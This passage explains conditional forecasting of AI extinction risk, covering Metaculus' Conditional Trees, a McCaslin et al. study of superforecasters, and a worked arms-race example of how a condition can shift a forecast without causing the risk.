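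A larger public version could reduce the influence of individual answers. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the chances of extinction from AI and of four of the study's most informative events. Forecasters also estimate the chance of extinction if each event happens and if it does not, so the two estimates can be compared directly.

A conditional forecast can be accurate even if the condition doesn't cause the danger. McCaslin and colleagues did not require a causal link between each event and the risk, or ask the experts whether there was one. The superforecasters lowered their estimate of the risk to 0.8 times the original on the condition that no aligned AGI existed by 2070, perhaps because they took this as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all, rather than that attempts to align it had failed.

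An arms race could mislead forecasters in the opposite direction. Suppose AI progress has an even chance of being fast or slow, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it is fast and 2 percent if it is slow. An arms race breaks out in 80 percent of the fast cases and 20 percent of the slow ones, but does not itself affect the risk. A perfect forecaster would then put the risk at 8.4 percent with an arms race and 3.6 percent without one, even though preventing the arms race would not change the risk.
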